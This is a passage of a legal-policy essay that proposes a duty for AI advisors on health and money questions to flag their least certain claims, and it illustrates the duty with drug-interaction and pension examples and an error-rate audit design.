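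The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used their product in serving a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents about the model and its instructions, and describe its known failures and appropriate uses. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud.

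The bill assumes that professionals can use this information to check the output. That is plausible for a radiologist who learns that a system often misses small fractures and can look at the scan again, but less so for a user who has three minutes for each patient and a document listing 40 possible failures. The immunity would not apply when consumers use an AI advisor directly, so the bill would not change the liability for a wrong answer to a patient at home.

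### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking for information about an individual answer. Under a 2016 statute, software that helps a health professional make a decision is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
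- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four conditions avoids FDA regulation as a device, which gives its maker a strong reason to explain the recommendations. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended describing the software's method, its underlying data and test results. It also recommended that the output include relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data. The agency relaxed parts of its approach in January 2026, but the requirement for independent review comes from the statute.

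Suppose a program recommends a dose of a blood thinner that patients with weak kidneys should take in smaller amounts. A general disclaimer that the program "may not account for all patient factors" would help the doctor very little. A specific warning, such as "This record has no kidney test since 2023, and this dose is for patients with normal kidneys," would give the doctor something to check.

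The guidance is not binding, and the exemption does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients, so a provider could not use it for a consumer AI advisor, however clearly the advisor explained its answers. A language model's explanation can also sound convincing without reflecting how the model produced the answer. The doctor therefore needs access to the kidney test or the guideline itself, not just the model's description of it.

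### Which rules reach the individual answer

A status notice discloses that the speaker is an AI or whether it has a professional license. A disclosure about the system describes its methods, limitations or average performance. A requirement about an individual answer sets out what the provider must do about the particular claim a user is reading.

| Rule or case | Main requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
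| Pieces settlement | Define accuracy figures and disclose limitations | Disclosure about the system |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | Stop making false or unsupported claims | No continuing disclosure about AI |
| DoNotPay order | Notify past subscribers of limitations | Disclosure about the system |
| California AB 3030 | Say that AI wrote the message and how to reach a human | Status notice, with a referral |
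| California AB 489 | Do not imply a health license | Status rule |
| Utah chatbot law | Say that the chatbot is AI | Status notice |
| New York S7263 | Identify the chatbot as AI and block certain advice | Status notice and a limit on individual answers |
| RISE Act | Publish technical documents and known failures | Disclosure about the system |
| FDA guidance | Let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation | Disclosure about the system and the individual answer |

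Two of the nine apply to individual answers. The New York bill would restrict what an answer may contain, but would not require the chatbot to express doubt about any part of it. Only the FDA guidance recommends something like a hedge, which is meant for clinicians, and the recommendation is for companies that want to avoid regulation. None of the nine requires an AI advisor to tell a consumer which part of an answer is uncertain.

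Status notices are common partly because they are easy to enforce. An official can check one with a screenshot, and a provider can write one without knowing how often its system is wrong.

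## A hedging duty for AI advisors, argued premise by premise

A legal duty to tell users which part of an answer is uncertain would go further than these status notices. The case for it rests on five premises:

1. AI models can signal which of their answers are likely to be wrong.
2. Existing law describes good warnings precisely enough for someone to check them.
3. Specific warnings change decisions where generic ones do not.
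4. Enforcement can reward specific warnings over vague ones.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost of excess caution.

Researchers have already proposed parts of such a duty. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* recommends a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. In *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Atf and Lewis (2025) propose a system that answers in full with a disclaimer when its uncertainty is low, gives a partial answer and points to an authoritative source when it is medium, and warns the user and recommends an expert when it is high. These responses vary with the answer, so they could inform users. But the stock explanations that come with them, such as "The model's confidence is limited," do not identify what might be wrong.

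### Can models signal their errors?

Many models state uncertainty badly by default, and an instruction to hedge barely helped OpenAI's GPT-5 in one test. It would be unfair to punish providers for failing to do what their systems cannot do.

Other models improved a great deal when researchers told them to hedge, so some systems have the ability. Atf and Lewis also cite work by Kamath, Jia and Liang, who trained a separate program to decide when a model should answer unfamiliar kinds of question. It let the model answer 56% of them, with 80% accuracy. The program's decisions are a useful signal, but users got no answer to the other 44%.

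An AI advisor can give much of a good warning without judging its own confidence. For example, it can say "I haven't seen a list of your other medicines." The provider can check logs to see whether the advisor opened a contract, and run tests to measure how often its answers about drug doses are wrong. The premise therefore supports a duty to disclose missing information and measured error rates, and to hedge wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, but not a duty to hedge every wrong answer.

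### Is the law precise enough to check?

In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit complained that the requirement of "meaningful cautionary statements" is "not itself meaningful". It rules out empty warnings but does not specify what would be enough. He also described a paradox in the safe harbor. A company needs it only if its forecast and cautions, taken together, are false or misleadingly incomplete, but in that case an investor can argue that the cautions were inadequate.

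The answer is to replace the word "meaningful" with narrower questions that records can usually settle, such as whether the warning stayed the same after the plant closed, whether the event had already happened, and whether the broker asked when the customer would need the money. An AI advisor also gives thousands of comparable answers, so an auditor can check whether its confidence is justified, which nobody could do with Baxter's forecasts for a single year.

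Existing law is least useful on probabilities, since *Asher* does not require companies to give any. A duty on AI advisors can follow the law on what advisors must say, but its test of calibration has to come from research.

### Do specific warnings change decisions?

Warnings often have small effects. Even with the best warnings in the FCA's experiment, most participants still recommended a high-risk product. Some warnings also make people more suspicious of everything, including correct answers.

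Generic warnings did worse in the experiments on past-performance notices. Hedging only a system's wrong statements helped people reject those statements, but no real provider could hedge that accurately, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that specific warnings improve some decisions.

### Can enforcement reward specific warnings?

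This premise is the weakest, because Cazier and colleagues found that US judges were more lenient toward longer or vaguer risk-factor disclosures. If courts enforced a hedging duty in the same way, a sensible provider would add "individual circumstances may affect this answer" to every answer.

Courts sometimes protect companies that give specific warnings. Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* describes a suit in which the court protected the forecasts of MongoDB, a database company, because its warnings gave substantive information about what could change customers' use of its products. In the American Express ruling, which the lawyer Cydney Posner summarizes, the court rejected a vague warning. These rulings show that judges can recognize a good warning, but a few examples do not outweigh a pattern across many lawsuits.

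Nelson and Pritchard provide better evidence for the premise. They found that companies at greater risk of being sued wrote clearer warnings and updated them more often.

But companies with little to fear from lawsuits did much less until the SEC required disclosure, and AI providers probably resemble them. A user who acts on a bad answer may never discover the mistake, and often loses too little to justify suing. A voluntary safe harbor would therefore give most providers little reason to change. Nelson and Pritchard also describe a study of small companies that the SEC exempted from some disclosures in 2008. Shares became harder to trade even in companies that kept disclosing voluntarily, though less so than in companies that stopped. The researchers concluded that a mandate may make disclosure more credible, because a company cannot stop disclosing when the news is bad.

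A mandate would still fail if judges decided whether each warning was adequate by reading it. They would compare the warning with everything that might have gone wrong, which would favor broad warnings. An auditor could instead compare thousands of warnings with the accuracy of the answers they accompany. A warning that appears on every answer would get no credit under this test, because it doesn't help distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

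The premise does not describe how US courts usually treat warnings, but a statute could make it true by adopting measured results as the legal test. No regulator has yet shown that such a test would work. Audits need expert graders, and an agency short of money might go back to checking that a notice is present. A legislature should try the method on one subject, such as drug combinations, before attaching penalties to the results.

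### Does the benefit exceed the cost of excess caution?

Easterbrook feared that a heavy burden would silence companies, and he quoted an earlier opinion warning that forecasting would be left to "securities analysts, newspaper columnists, and charlatans". A study that Nelson and Pritchard cite gives this fear some support. When the SEC extended its disclosure requirements to companies on a lightly regulated share market in 1999, many moved to an even less regulated one. A strict duty on AI advisors could likewise drive people to tools whose makers ignore it, including models that people download and run themselves.

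Whether hedging is worth users' time depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The invented advisor described earlier hedged 205 of its 1,000 answers, including 70 wrong ones. If every hedge leads to a ten-minute call to a pharmacist, users spend about 34 hours to avoid 70 errors, or about 29 minutes per error. That time is well spent if the error is a dangerous drug combination, but wasted if it concerns a few dollars in fund fees. If the provider withheld those 205 answers instead, users would lose the 135 that were correct.

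The premise therefore holds for answers that could cause serious harm, as long as regulators count refusals as a drawback. It does not justify a duty to hedge everything an AI advisor says about money or health.

### A draft of the duty

No legislature or regulator has proposed the duty drafted below, although most of its parts come from existing law. It would apply when an AI advisor suggests that a person act, or not act, on a question of money or health where a mistake could cause serious harm.

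1. The advisor must identify the important claim it is least sure of and the main factors that could make that claim wrong. If it has data to support a probability or range, it must give one. The first sentence comes from the US safe harbor, and the second goes further than the safe harbor does.

2. When the main risks change, the advisor's warnings must change too. This comes from *Asher*, in which the Seventh Circuit objected that Baxter's wording "remained fixed even as the risks changed". It cannot come from the statute, because the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 78u–5* states that the safe harbor creates no duty to update a forecast. The draft likewise covers new answers only, so an advisor need not track down everyone it answered last year.

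3. A provider that knows its advisor makes a certain kind of error must state this as a fact and give the measured rate. The source is the Ninth Circuit's *Construction Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko Inc* (2026), on warnings about risks that have already occurred. The court held that investors can show such a warning was misleading without proving that the company knew it was. Knowledge matters separately, when the court considers intent.

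4. If a missing fact could change the recommendation, the advisor must ask for it or explain how the answer depends on it. This comes from the suitability rule, under which FINRA requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to obtain and analyze facts about the customer. The draft is more lenient because it accepts a conditional answer.

5. The advisor must volunteer the serious risks and reasonable alternatives that would matter to this person, given what it knows about them. This is the test the UK Supreme Court set in *Montgomery*. According to *Update on the UK law on consent*, the judges found "something unreal" about expecting patients to ask about risks they have never heard of. *McCulloch* limits the list of alternatives to those that pass what Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) calls the professional practice test. The advisor could therefore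 leave out quack remedies.

6. No warning, disclaimer or contract term excuses a recommendation that lacks a reasonable basis or does not fit the person. This also comes from the suitability rules.

7. The provider must measure how often its hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, test whether users understand the hedges, and let an independent auditor repeat both tests. The UK's Consumer Duty is the model for testing users' understanding. The comparison of error rates comes from research on calibration, since securities law, the advice rules and consent law do not require it.

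### Two medicines

A 71-year-old who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for two weeks for a sore knee. They also take a diuretic (water pill) but do not mention it.

An AI advisor fails if it answers, "Ibuprofen is generally fine with lisinopril for short periods, although it may affect some people differently. I'm an AI, not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional before taking any medication."

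The reply contains a hedge, a disclaimer and a referral, but nothing about the kidneys, so the user has no reason to mention the water pill. The same reply would fit a question about a different pair of drugs.

This answer passes if its error rate is accurate: "Please don't start it yet. Do you take a water pill, or have you ever had kidney trouble? Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, can harm your kidneys. A water pill and your age both make that harm more likely. I'm confident about the interaction, but I can't tell how big the risk is for you without a recent kidney test. Acetaminophen is usually easier on the kidneys, if you have no liver disease and stay within the limit on the packet. In recent tests, about 8 in 100 of my answers on drug combinations contained a serious mistake, so check this with your pharmacist."

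The answer separates what the advisor is sure of from what it cannot know, and it mentions an alternative the user did not ask about. If the user replies that they do take a water pill, the advisor must take that into account. Telling them to go ahead for two weeks without a professional's approval would fail, even with warnings.

### A pension in one share

A 58-year-old asks whether to move a $240,000 pension into the shares of a chipmaker whose price has tripled in two years.

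An AI advisor's answer fails if it reads, "The company has strong growth prospects and could continue to outperform. However, all investments carry risk, past performance does not guarantee future results, and this is not financial advice. Consider your risk tolerance before deciding."

The warnings would apply to any share. The advisor also leaves the user to judge whether the investment suits them, although it has not asked for any of the facts FINRA lists, such as when they will need the money and what else they own.

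This answer passes: "I'd advise against moving all of it. Does your pension promise you a set income for life, and when will you start drawing on it? If it promises an income, moving it could mean giving up that guarantee for good. If it doesn't, and you need $16,000 a year, $240,000 would last 15 years without any growth, or seven and a half if the shares halved. I can't reliably estimate how likely the shares are to halve. The company's latest annual report shows that two customers provide 45% of its sales, and I can't see whether their contracts run past next year. A fund that holds hundreds of companies can also fall sharply, but it wouldn't depend on those two customers."

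The advisor gives no probability because it has no basis for one, and the draft does not require it to invent a figure. The advisor does state the size of a plausible loss in terms of the user's retirement. Katten similarly cautions companies that a specific warning may not protect them if it misstates how large a risk is.

Suppose the user replies that they will retire in 18 months and have no other savings, and the advisor repeats all these cautions but still recommends the shares. The advisor has warned the user well but has still broken the rule, because the recommendation does not fit the user's circumstances.

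### How an auditor could check

An auditor would begin with records of real conversations, with names removed, because a provider could train its system to behave well on a published test. Suppose an advisor gave 100,000 answers about drug combinations in three months and hedged 20,000 of them. The auditor draws 400 hedged and 400 unhedged answers at random, removes the hedges so they can't influence the graders, and asks pharmacists to mark serious errors.

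| | Answers given | Answers graded | Wrong in sample | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 20,000 | 400 | 100 (25%) | 5,000 |
| Not hedged | 80,000 | 400 | 16 (4%) | 3,200 |

About 8,200 of the 100,000 answers (8.2%) were wrong. The advisor hedged 5,000 of these (61%) and 15,000 of the 91,800 right answers (16%). It was therefore about 3.7 times as likely to hedge a wrong answer as a right one (the likelihood ratio), so a hedge is evidence that an answer is wrong.

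The estimate for unhedged answers is uncertain because it is based on only 16 errors. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 6.4%, or about 2,000 to 5,100 confident wrong answers. A regulator that wanted to set a limit of 3% would need a larger sample.

The audit could also change what the advisor tells users. The answer about the sore knee gave an error rate of 8% for drug combinations in general. That figure is a half-truth because the answer was hedged, and hedged answers are wrong 25% of the time.

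The auditor would then test whether people understand the hedges. It could show 300 users a sample of hedged answers and ask how likely each one is to be wrong, what might make it wrong and what they would do next. If most badly underestimate the risk, the hedges have failed.

A provider could game the comparison by adding many easy questions to the sample. Suppose it encouraged users to ask another 100,000 simple questions, such as whether they can take vitamin C with breakfast, and the advisor answered them all without hedging and made only 100 errors. The error rate for unhedged answers would fall from 4% to 1.8%, although the advisor would be no better at hard questions. The auditor can prevent this by grading easy and hard questions separately.

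A provider's ratio can also get worse when its advisor improves. Suppose engineers correct half of the 5,000 wrong answers that the advisor had hedged, but leave the hedges in place. Users are better off, yet the likelihood ratio falls from 3.7 to about 2.4, because more of the hedges now accompany right answers. A provider that cared only about the ratio would leave those errors alone. Regulators should therefore also track the total number of errors and the number of confident errors. They should track the share of questions the advisor refuses to answer as well, because otherwise an advisor could look excellent by refusing every hard question.

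### Differences from companies and doctors

Easterbrook thought that an incomplete caution from a company is usually better than none, because market professionals "know other tidbits" that put it in context, and the share price then reflects what they conclude. A stock analyst can work out, for example, what "continued price competition" might do to profits. A person alone with an AI advisor has no such help, and most patients cannot work out what "may interact with lisinopril" means for their kidneys. The advisor's warning must therefore state the consequence as well as the risk factor.

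Companies also have information about themselves that an AI advisor may lack about its own answers. Easterbrook assumed that Baxter "surely had developed internally" some estimate of how far its results might vary. A language model may have no reliable estimate to disclose, so the draft relies heavily on the provider's tests.

A doctor can see that a patient looks confused and explain the risk again, but an AI advisor will usually miss a puzzled expression. It can ask the user to repeat the main point, but the user can close the window instead of answering. Under the draft, understanding is tested across a sample of users because nobody can confirm it in every conversation.

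A doctor who explains a risk badly may mislead a few hundred patients in a year, while one badly worded instruction to an AI model could mislead millions of people in a week. But the provider can correct that instruction for everyone at once, and the large number of similar answers makes an audit possible.

### Other ways to regulate

Under strict liability, a provider would pay whenever a wrong answer caused harm, however careful it had been. Nobody would have to judge the wording of a warning, and the provider could choose the cheapest way to reduce errors. But many users would never discover the mistake or could not prove that it hurt them, and providers might block useful questions to avoid the risk. A narrower law could impose strict liability only for serious errors that the advisor had not hedged. Such a law would encourage providers to hedge everything, so it would need the same audit.

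A minimum accuracy standard addresses the problem more directly than a hedging duty does. If a provider can halve its errors at low cost, it should do that before it refines its hedges. But an advisor that is right 95% of the time still gives 50,000 wrong answers in every million, and an accuracy standard alone would not help users find them. A hedging duty can help with that, so the two work well together.

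Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, proposes duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality for companies whose AI systems cultivate a user's trust. Whether the duties apply would depend on how a company designs and markets its system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. A company could not remove them through boilerplate terms of service, and Marks argues that courts could impose them without new legislation. Solowey, in *AI will revolutionise financial advice*, looks instead to agency law, the old rules on what people owe when they act on someone else's behalf.

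A duty of loyalty would deal with hidden commissions much better than a hedging duty, since Marks would ban kickbacks outright. The duty of care is less definite. It would require competence suited to what the system "was built to do and what it can actually do", so courts would have to decide what the advisor should tell a user about a doubtful claim. The draft could specify this.

The most fundamental criticism comes from the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that lawmakers should largely give up on mandated disclosure. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concludes that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* surveys its use in consumer lending, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights. It attributes the failure to the politics that make disclosure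 laws easy to pass, the incentives of those who must disclose, and people's limited ability to use what they receive. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider 2015) urges policymakers to ask which problems need regulation at all, and what would help.

Their critics in The Regulatory Review draw different conclusions. One scholar points to disclosure policies that have succeeded, and another accuses the pair of overreaching. A third response accepts that disclosure usually fails but blames weak market regulation, for which disclosure serves as a "fig leaf".

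Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about most standing disclaimers, and experiments on such notices largely support them. Their argument applies less strongly to a short warning about one claim, given just as the user is deciding what to do. The draft also goes beyond disclosure by requiring the advisor to ask questions and forbidding unsuitable recommendations. But it could still fail in the way Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. Each warning in the answer about the sore knee is reasonable, yet a user who gets seven sentences of caution every time may stop reading them. If tests of users' understanding showed no improvement, a legislature should drop the disclosure requirements and keep the rest.

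### Free-speech limits

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make businesses speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" arrangements to disclose that clients who lost might still owe court costs. States can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

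*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows how a simple status notice can fail this test. California had required unlicensed pregnancy centers to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. The Court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the 29-word notice, required in as many as 13 languages, was too burdensome.

A rule that makes providers publish a measured error rate would probably be the easiest part of the draft to defend, because the rate is a fact about their own product. The state can less clearly make an advisor identify its least certain claim, since a provider could object that this is a judgment and not a fact. The rule on alternatives would be hardest to defend when the subject is controversial, such as abortion. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court treated informed consent rules for doctors more leniently because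 they accompany a medical procedure, but an AI advisor performs no procedure. Courts also have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what an AI system writes.

A legislature could reduce the constitutional risk by making the duty voluntary and shielding compliant providers from some lawsuits, but providers with little fear of lawsuits might ignore it.

---

*This note is for the editor, not for print.* I left out S7, the 2018 working paper, because permission to use it is still unresolved. I based the sentence on Cazier and colleagues on the published abstract. The free-speech cases and the drug facts in the lisinopril example come from general knowledge and need checking. The earlier editor's note is still in the text, at the end of the section on boilerplate warnings.
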